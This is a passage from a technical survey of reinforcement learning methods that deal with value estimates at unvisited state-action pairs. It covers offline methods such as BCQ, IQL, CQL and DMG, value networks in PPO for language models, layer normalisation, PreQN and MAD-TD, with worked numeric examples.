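Tabular Q-learning can avoid consulting unvisited pairs if the maximum in its target covers only the actions that the data contain at the next state. Fujimoto and colleagues call this batch-constrained Q-learning. In the earlier example, the recorded routes were A–B–C and D–B–E. Suppose that only E gives a reward. The data contain both steps out of B, so the target for the step from A to B uses the value of going on to E. The agent learns to go from A to E, although no recorded route did so. If B also had an untried action with an initial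 value of 5, no target would use that value.

Fujimoto and colleagues proved that in a finite problem without randomness, the values converge to those of the best policy that takes only recorded actions. From any state in the data, this policy does at least as well as the one that collected them. The theorem requires every recorded next state to have a recorded action, unless it ends the episode, and data collected as whole episodes satisfy this. One visit to each pair is enough, because a second would have the same outcome. The guarantee fails when outcomes are random, because a few samples can give the wrong probabilities.

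Continuous states are a bigger obstacle, because the agent almost never returns to exactly the same state. Each next state then has only one recorded action, so the maximum is just that action's value, and the method only adds up the rewards that followed. To improve on the data, the learner has to consider actions recorded in similar states, which requires generalisation.

BCQ, the deep version, gets this from a generative model, a network that learns to produce actions like those in the data for a given state. For each recorded transition, it builds the target as follows:

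1. The generative model proposes n actions for the next state.
2. A perturbation network shifts each proposal by at most Φ, in the direction that raises its estimated value.
3. Two Q-networks estimate the value of each shifted action. BCQ combines the two estimates, with weight λ on the lower one and 1 − λ on the higher one.
4. The largest combined estimate, discounted and added to the reward, becomes the target for both Q-networks.

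The third step penalises actions whose value estimates differ between the networks, and large differences are more likely where data are scarce. Suppose λ is 0.75 and the networks estimate one action's value as 5 and 4 and another's as 8 and 2. The combined estimates are 4.25 and 3.5, so BCQ ranks the first action higher, although the second has the higher average. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, BCQ imitates the data. With many proposals and a Φ as wide as the action range, it approaches ordinary Q-learning.

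Fujimoto and colleagues tested BCQ on simulated robots with the three kinds of data on which DDPG had failed, and with a fourth set of 100,000 transitions from an expert that took random actions 30% of the time and noisy ones otherwise. Only BCQ matched or beat the data-collecting policy on every task, and it used the same settings throughout. Its value estimates stayed stable, unlike DDPG's. Plain imitation did better on the clean expert data but did poorly on the noisy set, where BCQ clearly outperformed the demonstrator.

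### A maximum over what the data contain

BCQ still evaluates new actions produced by its generative model. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduced IQL, whose targets never use the value of an unrecorded action.

A simpler way to avoid consulting unvisited pairs is to update each value using the next action recorded in the data. This gives the value of the policy that collected the data, and the agent then improves on that policy once. This one-step approach fails when good behaviour is rare. Suppose a maze has ten junctions in a row, and the recorded agents took the correct turn half the time at each, with any wrong turn ending the attempt. About one attempt in a thousand reached the goal. If the goal gives a reward of 1 and there is no discounting, the correct turn at the first junction has a value of 1/512, or about 0.002,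 under that policy, and the wrong turn has a value of 0. A small estimation error can hide the difference. Taking the maximum over recorded actions at every junction instead gives the correct turn a value of 1.

IQL obtains such a maximum from a lopsided regression. It trains a second network, V(s), towards the values of the recorded actions, using the loss

|τ − 1(u < 0)| × u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

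The term 1(u < 0) is 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. Squared errors therefore have weight τ where V is too low and 1 − τ where it is too high. The τ-expectile minimises this loss. Suppose a state has four recorded actions, three worth 0 and one worth 1. At the minimum, τ(1 − V) = (1 − τ) × 3V, so V = τ/(3 − 2τ).

| τ | V |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 (the average) |
| 0.7 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 |
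| 0.99 | 0.97 |

An expectile rises with τ but never exceeds the largest value in the sample, so it approaches that value as τ approaches 1. Kostrikov and colleagues use this to prove that, in the limit, V becomes the maximum over only the actions in the data.

The approximation is worse when the best action is rare. If one recorded action in a hundred has value 1 and the rest have value 0, V is 0.08 at τ = 0.9 and 0.5 at τ = 0.99. Raising τ further makes the regression harder, and *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports that setting τ too high cut IQL's total score by 16%.

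The second network also prevents lucky outcomes from inflating the values. IQL trains Q towards r + γV(s′) with an ordinary squared error, which averages over random outcomes. If a single lopsided regression with τ = 0.9 handled both actions and outcomes, an action that gives a reward of 10 half the time and 0 otherwise would get a value of 9 instead of 5.

The policy is trained last, by weighted imitation of the recorded actions. Each action has the weight exp(β(Q − V)), so the policy mostly copies actions whose Q is higher than V. In the four-action example, with τ = 0.9 and β = 10, the good action has a weight of about 12 and each of the others about 0.0006.

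*Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares IQL with earlier methods and with its own method, DMG, which uses values slightly outside the data. The table gives average scores over 15 datasets of simulated walking and running and six in which an ant robot must find its way through a maze. A score of 0 means random behaviour, and 100 means expert performance or, in the mazes, reaching the goal every time.

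| Method | Walking and running | Ant mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 52.3 | 20.6 |
| One-step values | 69.4 | 18.8 |
| BCQ | 64.5 | 23.8 |
| IQL | 68.9 | 65.4 |
| DMG | 78.9 | 73.2 |

IQL has no advantage over one-step values in walking and running tasks, where many of the datasets already contain nearly optimal episodes. The datasets for the larger mazes contain few or none, so the agent must join parts of different routes, as in the example with ten junctions.

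### Complete returns and fresh rollouts

A learner can also avoid using the values of other pairs by training on returns, the rewards that actually followed each visited pair. In offline learning, these returns describe the recorded behaviour, so they have the same weakness as one-step values. Decision Transformer, which learns to produce the recorded actions that led to a given return, scored 0 on all four medium and large mazes in Kostrikov and colleagues' tests. Training on returns does not remove errors at unvisited pairs either. In Ostrovski and colleagues' forked experiment, the copied agent's performance collapsed even when it trained on observed returns.

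An agent that can restart from any state can do better by continuing from there many times with its current policy and averaging the results. Few physical systems can be restarted this way, but a language model can, because its state is just the text so far.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method for training language models by reinforcement learning, normally uses a value network instead. For a mathematical problem, the network takes a partial solution as input and estimates the chance that the model will finish it correctly. The change in this estimate over a reasoning step determines how much credit the step gets. The data come from the current policy, so there is no offline gap, but a long partial solution almost never recurs. Each one comes with a single outcome, right or wrong, so the network can estimate the chance only by generalising from others.

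Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, measured how well this works. They had a 7-billion-parameter model finish its own partial solutions 256 times each, which gave nearly exact values for comparison. They then sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the value network rated the best one highest. For most of training, it did so about one time in five, which is the rate expected by chance. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution, perhaps because early steps resemble the training data and later ones vary more. Bootstrapping did not cause the errors, because the network trained on complete returns.

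The network explained 70% to 90% of the variation in values, so it was well trained by the usual measure. These findings are compatible if most of the variation lies between easy and hard problems, because a network can learn which problems the model tends to solve without learning which step helps.

VinePPO replaces the network with nine fresh rollouts from each step. Its estimates were within 0.05 of the reference 70% to 90% of the time, while the network's share rose only gradually to 65%. The average of nine yes-or-no outcomes cannot be within 0.05 of a true chance of 0.5, so many partial solutions must have been almost certain to succeed or to fail. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO with both models and on both sets of problems. Each training step took up to five times as long with the 1.1-billion-parameter model and twice as long with the larger one. VinePPO still reached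 PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with the smaller model and two thirds of the time with the larger one.

Doubling the length of a solution roughly quadruples the text needed for rollouts, because it doubles both the number of steps to evaluate and the length of each continuation. *ProAct* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model needed three to six seconds for each step of an interactive task, too slow for repeated rollouts. The researchers instead used a random player, which could finish over 1,000 games of the puzzle 2048 in under three seconds. These rollouts estimate the value of playing at random, which is useful only if it ranks positions much as the model's own play would.

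Many developers have dropped the value network without replacing it. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) notes that recent reasoning systems compare each response with others to the same prompt. If two of eight responses are correct, the average reward is 0.25, and every token of a correct response gets the same credit of 0.75. No value estimate depends on generalisation, but a useless step in a correct solution gets as much credit as the decisive one.

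Researchers have also tried to make the value network itself more accurate. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, trained value networks with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on a fixed policy and found that the larger ones were no more accurate. The standard network picked the best of eight candidate steps 20% of the time, against 12.5% for chance. A network that writes out its reasoning before giving a value did so 33% of the time, and had about half the standard network's error on a set of unfamiliar, harder problems. Training with it raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks to 51.9%, compared with 50.4% for the standard network and 50.2% for a method that uses no value network. This small gain took about 2.1 times the computation of PPO.

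*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the problem to how updates spread. The network's estimates stayed nearly flat along a solution, even where repeated rollouts showed the chance of success changing sharply. One cause is that every position in a response has the same target. For a successful response, where the target is 1, predicting 0.2 early and 0.8 late gives a mean squared error of 0.34, while predicting 0.5 throughout gives 0.25. Partial solutions rarely repeat, so this bias towards flat estimates doesn't average out as it would over many responses that share the same partial solution. The other cause is that neighbouring positions differ by one token and have very similar gradients, so the kernel between them is large and hundreds of updates push their values together.

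Training the network at only three well-separated positions per response reduced both effects. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.6% to 45.6% with a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 48.5% to 50.5% with an 8-billion-parameter model. Three randomly placed positions gave no improvement, so spacing mattered as well as number. Flattening also occurred in the slippery-ice maze and worsened in larger versions of it, so the problem is not limited to language.

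*FOCUS* (2026) combines the two approaches. It runs a limited number of extra rollouts from selected states, then trains the value network on the results so that they also improve its estimates elsewhere.

### What generalisation remains

Methods such as IQL remove unrecorded actions from the targets, but the network still shares its weights across the recorded pairs, which can be enough to cause divergence. In the two-state example with one transition from each state, the targets use only the values of recorded states, yet each fit still multiplies the weight by 1.10.

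IQL depends on generalisation to improve on the data. When each state has only one recorded action, the expectile of that action's value is the value itself, so V can approximate a maximum only because the network pools similar states. This pooling can cause errors. Driving straight on gets a car through a gap in a fence, but a metre to the side it hits the fence. A network that treats the two positions as similar will give both a high value, even though it never evaluates an unrecorded action.

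The policy may also produce actions that are not in the dataset. IQL's policy network outputs an average action and a spread. If the hard left and hard right turns in the earlier tree example are equally good, the best-fitting average action is straight ahead, into the tree.

In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) examined how much these later stages matter. In 15,488 runs across eight environments, they combined methods for learning values with methods for turning values into a policy, and varied the amount of data for each stage separately. The choice of policy method often mattered more than the choice of value method.

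IQL trains its policy by weighted imitation of recorded actions. An alternative adjusts the policy's own action towards higher estimated value, with a penalty for straying from the recorded action. Weighted imitation did worse than or about the same as this alternative in 15 of 16 settings. On one walking task, with the same IQL values, the alternative scored 191 and weighted imitation scored 99. Park and colleagues point out that weighted imitation can only produce averages of recorded actions and, with large weights, learns from a small part of the data. The alternative relies on value estimates for actions just outside the data, but in these experiments the policy did not influence value training, so the policy's mistakes could not enter the value targets.

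To find where the remaining errors were, Park and colleagues trained IQL agents offline on six tasks, then let them continue learning by acting, and measured how far their actions were from an expert's. On many tasks, the distance stayed flat in states from the original data and shrank only in states that the agent itself visited. The distance in the agent's own states was the best predictor of its score. They conclude that current methods may already act about as well as they can in states from the data, and that they are often limited by how they act in unfamiliar states. The flat distances are weaker evidence for the first claim, because a policy can differ from one particular expert and still be good, or stay equally wrong throughout.

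Two remedies helped. Datasets from an expert with more random noise in its actions generally gave better policies, even though the recorded actions were worse, because they covered more states. The other remedy works after training, without changing the data. In each state it meets, the agent shifts its action a little in the direction in which the frozen value network's estimate rises:

a ← a + β ∇ₐQ(s, a)

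This method improved scores on many of the eight tasks tested. It uses the network at pairs whose state and action are both new, so the gain depends entirely on the network generalising well over short distances.

### A little generalisation in the targets

Mao and colleagues argue that targets should use short-range generalisation too. They prove that, under smoothness conditions and with a small learning rate, an update at a recorded action changes the value of a nearby action almost as if the learner had trained on that nearby action. The difference between the two changes in value grows with the distance between the actions.

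The DMG method therefore mixes two estimates in its target. One is the value of an action from a policy that must stay near good recorded actions, and the other is IQL's estimate of the value of the best recorded action. If these are 6 and 4 and the first has weight λ = 0.25, the target uses 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 4 = 4.5.

When the nearby estimates are right, Mao and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as the best one that takes only recorded actions. When they are wrong, the mixture limits the damage. If values can vary by at most 0.1 within the allowed distance and the discount factor is 0.99, the overestimate relative to targets with only recorded actions is at most

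0.25 × 0.1 × 0.99/(1 − 0.99) ≈ 2.5

With λ = 1 the limit would be 9.9. The mixture reduces the new error added at each step. Once an error is part of a recorded pair's value, however, later targets pass it on at the full discount factor, so the bound still contains 1/(1 − γ).

In the comparison above, DMG scored higher than IQL on both groups of tasks. Adding DMG to two newer methods that also use only recorded actions raised one method's average score over nine walking and running datasets from 80.6 to 88.1 and the other's from 83.1 to 89.4. The gains were largest on data from mediocre policies and mostly vanished on data that included expert episodes.

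DMG also changes how IQL derives its policy, and Park and colleagues' results suggest that this change alone could produce some of the gain. To test the targets separately, Mao and colleagues varied λ and kept the policy penalty fixed. Estimated values rose with λ and, on some tasks, diverged when λ was large. A moderate λ gave the best scores, so including nearby values in the targets seems to contribute to the gain. The right amount depends on the task, and Mao and colleagues acknowledge that DMG may be too cautious where a network generalises well across all actions.

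## Changing what the network predicts at unvisited pairs

The methods in the previous section restrict which state-action pairs can enter the targets. Other methods let the targets use unvisited pairs but try to change the values the network predicts for them, by lowering those values, altering how the network generalises, or training it on substitutes for the missing data.

### Taking the lower of two estimates

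Clipped double Q-learning, which Scott Fujimoto, Herke van Hoof and David Meger introduced in 2018 as part of TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower of their values in the target. The actor is trained to choose actions that one critic rates highly, so the other critic can limit the effect of that critic's overestimates on the target.

In the earlier example, ten actions are all worth 0, and the errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1. One critic's largest estimate averages 0.82. If a second critic with independent errors also estimates the value of the chosen action, the lower of the two estimates averages −0.015. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bias then settles at about −1.5, compared with 81 for one critic.

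The same rule gives values that are too low when there are few actions to choose from. With a single action in each state, the lower of the two estimates averages −0.33, and the bias settles at −33. The correction also requires the critics to make different mistakes, but both train on the same data and targets. If both overestimate the values of unrecorded actions, the lower estimate is also too high. Voelcker and colleagues point out that the critics' errors may not be independent in complex problems.

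An ensemble extends the idea to more critics. As in BCQ, an action on which the critics disagree can rank below one with a lower average estimate, so disagreement serves as a substitute for a count of visits. Offline methods that use ensembles or other conservative estimates have averaged above 90 on the standard walking and running datasets, where 100 is expert performance. But an ensemble takes a lot of computation to train, and disagreement does not reveal an error that all the critics share.

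### Penalising high values

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Aviral Kumar, Aurick Zhou, George Tucker and Sergey Levine introduced in 2020, lowers the values of unrecorded actions directly. For each recorded pair (s, a), it minimises

½ [Q(s, a) − target]² + c × [ log Σ_b exp Q(s, b) − Q(s, a) ]

The sum runs over all actions b in state s, and c sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm of the sum is a smooth version of the maximum, so the penalty is large when some action has a much higher estimate than the recorded one.

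Suppose the recorded action has an estimate of 1 and two unvisited actions have estimates of 3 and 0. The penalty pushes each estimate down in proportion to its share of the sum of exponentials, which is 0.11 for the recorded action and 0.84 and 0.04 for the unvisited ones. It also pushes the recorded action's estimate up with a strength of 1. Overall, the recorded action's estimate rises, and the penalty mainly lowers the estimate of the unvisited action that a maximum would have selected.

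In a table, the squared error limits how far the recorded action's value can rise, while the values of unvisited actions keep falling, ever more slowly. The greedy policy therefore chooses recorded actions. Kumar and his co-authors proved that, under certain conditions, a large enough c keeps the estimated value of the learned policy at or below its true value.

Too strong a penalty can also put recorded actions in the wrong order. Suppose both actions in a state end the episode. A common one makes up 90% of the data there and pays 0, and a rare one makes up 10% and pays 1. At the minimum, each estimate equals

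reward − c × (share of the exponentials / share of the data − 1)

With c = 0.1, the rare action gets 0.49 and the common one 0.06. With c = 1, they get −0.77 and 0.20, so the agent chooses the common action, which is worse.

*Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood* more broadly criticises both policy constraints and penalties for treating everything outside the data as hazardous, and so suppressing estimates that the network would have got right by generalising. The harm depends on which values are lowered. In the two-joint arm experiment of Weltevrede and colleagues, very low values did little harm as long as they respected the symmetry of the task.

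*Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood* adds a little noise to a recorded action and trains the value of the altered action towards the value of the recorded one. This raises neighbouring values that a constraint has made too low and lowers those that are too high. If the recorded estimates are within 0.05 of the truth, and true values vary by less than 0.05 over the distance the noise covers, the new targets are within 0.1 of the truth.

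On a simulated double pendulum, this method estimated values more accurately than TD3+BC, which adds imitation of recorded actions to TD3. TD3+BC constrains the policy, so the comparison does not show how much harm CQL's penalty does. The paper leaves open how to learn values for actions far from the data.

Penalties do not always prevent divergence either. Yue and colleagues trained several popular offline methods on a random 1% of the transitions in nine walking and running datasets. All the methods diverged, including CQL, which scored about 50 points in total across nine tasks where an expert would score 900. One likely reason is that CQL lowers values only in states where a recorded transition starts. In a random 1% sample, a recorded transition starts from only about one in a hundred of the next states, so most targets use values that the penalty has not directly changed.

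Voelcker and colleagues note that strong pessimistic penalties of this kind are also highly detrimental online, where the agent can act, because they stop it from exploring efficiently.

### Normalising the layers

Training a ReLU network at one point can change its predictions at distant points more than at nearby ones. Yue and colleagues computed the kernel of a network with two inputs and 10,000 hidden units. An update that changes the prediction at (0.1, 0.2) changes the prediction at the distant point (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much. Values can then diverge if the targets use the prediction at the distant point.

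Layer normalisation removes the cause, which is the linear growth of ReLU networks outside the data. For each input, it subtracts the mean of the signals entering a layer's units and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose three units receive signals of 1, 2 and 6. For an input ten times further out along the same line, the signals are about 10, 20 and 60. Normalisation gives −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39 in both cases, so the network's output levels off.

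*WOMBET* (2026), a method for transferring experience from one environment to another, writes this limit as a formula. The design comes from an algorithm called RLPD, which Philip Ball and colleagues published in 2023. If ψ is the list of normalised signals in the last hidden layer and w is the list of output weights, then

|Q(s, a)| = |w · ReLU(ψ)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖ψ‖

The inequality holds because ReLU only replaces negative entries with 0, which cannot increase the list's Euclidean length. If the network does not also learn to rescale them, 256 normalised signals have length √256 = 16, so no input, however extreme, can have a value above 16‖w‖. The weights can still grow during training, so the formula does not by itself prevent divergence.

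The evidence that layer normalisation helps in practice is strong. Yue and colleagues trained a TD3 agent on data from a simulated walking robot and found that layer normalisation kept both their eigenvalue measure and the estimated values low. Weight decay and dropout, two common ways to reduce overfitting, did not. Batch normalisation, which rescales signals using statistics of the whole batch, worked at first but later led to large oscillations.

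They also added layer normalisation to Diffusion Q-learning, an offline method that keeps its policy close to recorded actions. On a large ant maze, the original method with a weak constraint did well at first, but then its values diverged and its score fell to 0. With a strong constraint, it scored 0 throughout because the recorded routes were poor. With layer normalisation, the weak constraint worked. The average final score over six ant mazes rose from 29.6 to 80.8, compared with 63.0 for IQL. The average best score during training rose only from 75.4 to 87.4, so most of the gain came from not losing what the agent had already learned.

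On the 1% datasets, layer normalisation raised CQL's total from 50 to 300 and TD3+BC's from 70 to 228. On the full datasets it made little difference.

Bounded values can still be wrong. On the four datasets in *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, the highest-valued actions almost always lay at the edge of the allowed range, even with layer normalisation. A function that rises at the edge of the data and then levels off still has its highest values outside the data. In the earlier torque example, an estimate of 1.1 at full torque would be a smaller error than 1.44, but the agent would still prefer full torque to the best action, which is worth 1.

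### Cancelling the kernel within a batch

Layer normalisation changes the kernel, while PreQN, the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, leaves it alone and corrects for it at each update. An ordinary update multiplies the errors in a batch by the kernel matrix K. PreQN first solves the equation

K Z = errors

for an adjusted list of errors, Z, and updates the weights with Z. The kernel then turns Z back into the original errors, and each pair in the batch moves only towards its own target.

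Suppose a batch contains pairs A and B, with kernel entries of 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 between them. A has an error of 1 and B is correct. With a learning rate of 0.1, an ordinary update raises A by 0.1 but also raises B by 0.05, making B wrong. PreQN replaces the errors with 1.33 and −0.67, which raises A by 0.1 and leaves B unchanged.

The calculation is exact only for small steps, so PreQN checks whether the actual changes in the batch's predictions point in nearly the same direction as the errors, and shrinks the step until they do. If the pairs are too alike for an exact solution to exist, as with A and B in the one-weight model, PreQN uses the closest fit.

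PreQN does not stop an update from changing the predicted values of pairs outside the batch. If an unvisited pair C has a kernel entry of 0.8 with both A and B, the ordinary update raises C's value by 0.08 and PreQN raises it by 0.053. A target that uses C's value therefore still moves, and there is no data to correct that value.

Achiam and colleagues tested PreQN on five simulated robots against TD3 and SAC, another widely used actor-critic algorithm. PreQN used one critic and plain gradient steps, with no target network. It did better than TD3 and SAC on some tasks, such as the ant, and worse on others, such as the hopping robot. Since PreQN lacked most of the usual safeguards, these results support their view that the kernel is a main cause of instability. PreQN with ReLU networks still diverged occasionally, and a lower learning rate fixed this but hurt performance. PreQN was also more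 than 50% slower than SAC, partly because it needs a separate gradient for every pair in the batch.

### Generating the missing transitions

None of these methods adds information about the unvisited pairs. Voelcker and colleagues argue that agents lack this information when they train heavily on little experience. The update-to-data ratio is the number of training updates per environment step. A high ratio should let the agent learn more from each transition, but it often makes training unstable.

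To find out why, they trained a TD3 agent to make a simulated dog walk. The agent already used clipped double Q-learning and a network design that limits the size of its internal signals. They measured its temporal-difference error in three ways:

- **Training error** uses transitions from the replay buffer.
- **Validation error** uses similar transitions that they set aside, about 5% of the total.
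- **On-policy error** starts from the states in the validation set, but resets the simulator to each one and tries the action that the current policy would choose.

The critic's validation error, measured on unseen transitions like those it was trained on, was higher than its training error. Its on-policy error, measured on the current policy's actions, was higher still. If the critic had merely memorised its training data, the validation and on-policy errors would have been about equally high.

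They then compared update ratios of 1, 8 and 16. The higher the ratio, the more the agent overestimated its values. Training never diverged completely, because new experience kept arriving, but the large overestimates from early in training took a long time to fade.

A proof for linear value functions points to the same cause. The average update consists of a part that is always stable and a remainder that depends on how the current policy differs from those that filled the buffer. The remainder is zero when these policies match, but otherwise it can make learning unstable.

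As a remedy, MAD-TD trains a model of the environment alongside the critic. For 5% of each batch, or about 26 of 512 transitions, it keeps the state from the buffer but replaces the recorded action with the one the current policy would choose. The model predicts the reward and next state, and the critic trains on the result. In the earlier example of the two routes, the pair (L, right) would then get its own target.

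The model must also generalise to untried actions, so it could be as wrong as the critic. Voelcker and colleagues expect it to do better because the policy constantly searches for actions that the critic overrates, while the model's prediction errors do not depend on that search. They add that early in training, a slightly wrong value that converges is more useful than one that diverges.

When the measurements on the dog were repeated with model data, the gap between on-policy and validation error closed. The early overestimates disappeared on all the hardest tasks, which use the dog and a humanoid. As the update ratio rose, scores on the dog tasks improved or held steady with model data, but stagnated or fell without it. Only the hardest task, making the dog run, gained much from a higher ratio, so the stability helped more than the extra updates did.

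MAD-TD matched or beat two strong alternatives and reached high scores sooner. The alternatives were TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned model, and BRO, which is designed for high update ratios and periodically resets its networks to random weights. BRO performed poorly without the resets, while MAD-TD gained almost nothing from them.

Further tests support the explanation that the missing pairs were the problem:

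- When the model simulated random actions instead of the policy's, scores fell to about the level of the agent without model data.
- SynthER, which uses another generative model to add more transitions like those in the buffer, failed on most of the hard tasks, and its values diverged quickly.
- A smaller model gave lower scores, so accuracy matters, although even a model with 64 hidden units gave some benefit.
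- Using much more than 5% brought little gain, and using a very large share made performance worse, which suggests that the agent was learning to exploit the model's errors.

MAD-TD depends on the environment being predictable enough to model. It starts only from states that earlier policies visited, so it corrects value estimates for unfamiliar actions but not for unfamiliar states. It did worse than BRO on some simple tasks, and it learned slowly where rewards were rare, because accurate values do not help an agent find a reward in the first place.

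A model can also help without generating data. In *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) introduced MR.Q, which learns features of state-action pairs that predict the reward and the next state, and uses those features as the critic's input. They prove that a linear critic's value error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest error in these predictions, where errors in the next state's features count in proportion to the critic's weights. The largest error is taken over all pairs, including unvisited ones, so the bound is small only if the model also predicts well at unvisited pairs. MR.Q did well across 118 environments with the same settings in each, but those results do not show how accurate its values are at unvisited pairs.

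### Extra states and missing rewards

More data can help a network generalise even when the targets are poor. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2026) trained a DQN on 200 versions of a four-room maze and tested it on 200 others with different combinations of goal and doorway positions. Adding a small fraction of random transitions to the replay buffer barely changed performance on the training mazes and slightly improved it on the new ones, but it increased the average value error over all states in the training mazes.

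In a smaller example, an agent starts at one of the four ends of a cross and must reach the centre. Each training version has its own background colour and starting position, so along the best routes the colour predicts the right move perfectly. A network that learns the colour instead of the position fails on a new colour. Visiting all four ends in every version breaks the link between colour and move.

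The errors arise because the targets for random steps can use actions the agent has never tried. Wrong targets can create new false patterns, which should hurt generalisation. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore designed Explore-Go, which begins each training episode with a random number of exploratory steps, discards them, and trains the agent on the steps that follow. The agent then follows its own policy from many more states, so it sees the results of the actions its targets use.

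Explore-Go had lower value errors and generalised better than the ordinary DQN, although it trained on fewer transitions. A method that explored more throughout training covered more state-action pairs but had larger value errors and generalised worse than Explore-Go. Weltevrede and colleagues caution that these results do not fully isolate the trade-off between coverage and accuracy.

In other problems, the agent can visit a pair without ever seeing its reward. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) simulated a robot that waters plants in a room where it receives rewards only in the left half. They trained one network on the rewards from the left half and used its predictions to train a DQN on the whole room. As in the two-world problem, no algorithm can be sure of the correct behaviour. Yet the robot watered the plants almost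 equally well on both sides, and the reward network's squared error on the right was only 1.004 times its error on the left.

This worked because the plants really were alike. When the researchers added cacti to the right half, the robot watered them about as often as the other plants, even though watering a cactus loses it a point. The cacti had a different code in the robot's input, but nothing in its data showed that the difference mattered. The ratio of the error on the right to the error on the left rose to about two billion, partly because the error on the left was tiny.

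They then tested a cautious version in a garden where the robot could see the results of watering cacti, but the unmonitored half also contained unfamiliar kinds of plant. They trained 500 reward networks from different random starts and repeatedly improved the policy against the worst of ten drawn from the 500. With a single reward network, the robot watered one unfamiliar kind 4.0 times per episode, more often than it watered ordinary plants in the monitored half, though this varied widely between runs. The code for this kind was 1, 0, 0, the opposite of the cactus's 0, 1, 1, which may be why the network predicted such a high reward for watering it. The cautious policy watered it about a fifth as often and watered ordinary plants slightly more. This caution would have been a mistake if the unfamiliar plants had needed water.

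### What each method takes for granted

Each method makes some assumption about the pairs that the data lack, and the table gives the consequence when that assumption is false.

| Method | Assumption about unvisited pairs | If the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped double Q-learning | Two critics make different mistakes there | Their shared overestimate enters the target |
| Ensemble | Critics disagree where they are wrong | Errors that all critics share go uncorrected |
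| Conservative Q-learning | Untried actions are seldom worth the risk | The agent passes over better actions |
| Smoothing towards recorded actions | Neighbouring actions have similar values | A harmful action next to a good one looks good |
| Layer normalisation | Values level off away from the data | Values stay limited, but the agent may still prefer extreme actions |
| PreQN | Most of the harm comes from spread within a batch | Values outside the batch drift and can still diverge |
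| MAD-TD | A learned model predicts outcomes there better than the critic predicts values | The agent exploits the model's errors |
| Added random transitions | Wider coverage outweighs less accurate targets | The network learns new false patterns |
| Learned reward network | Rewards follow the same pattern as where the agent can see them | The agent repeats harmful actions without any correction |
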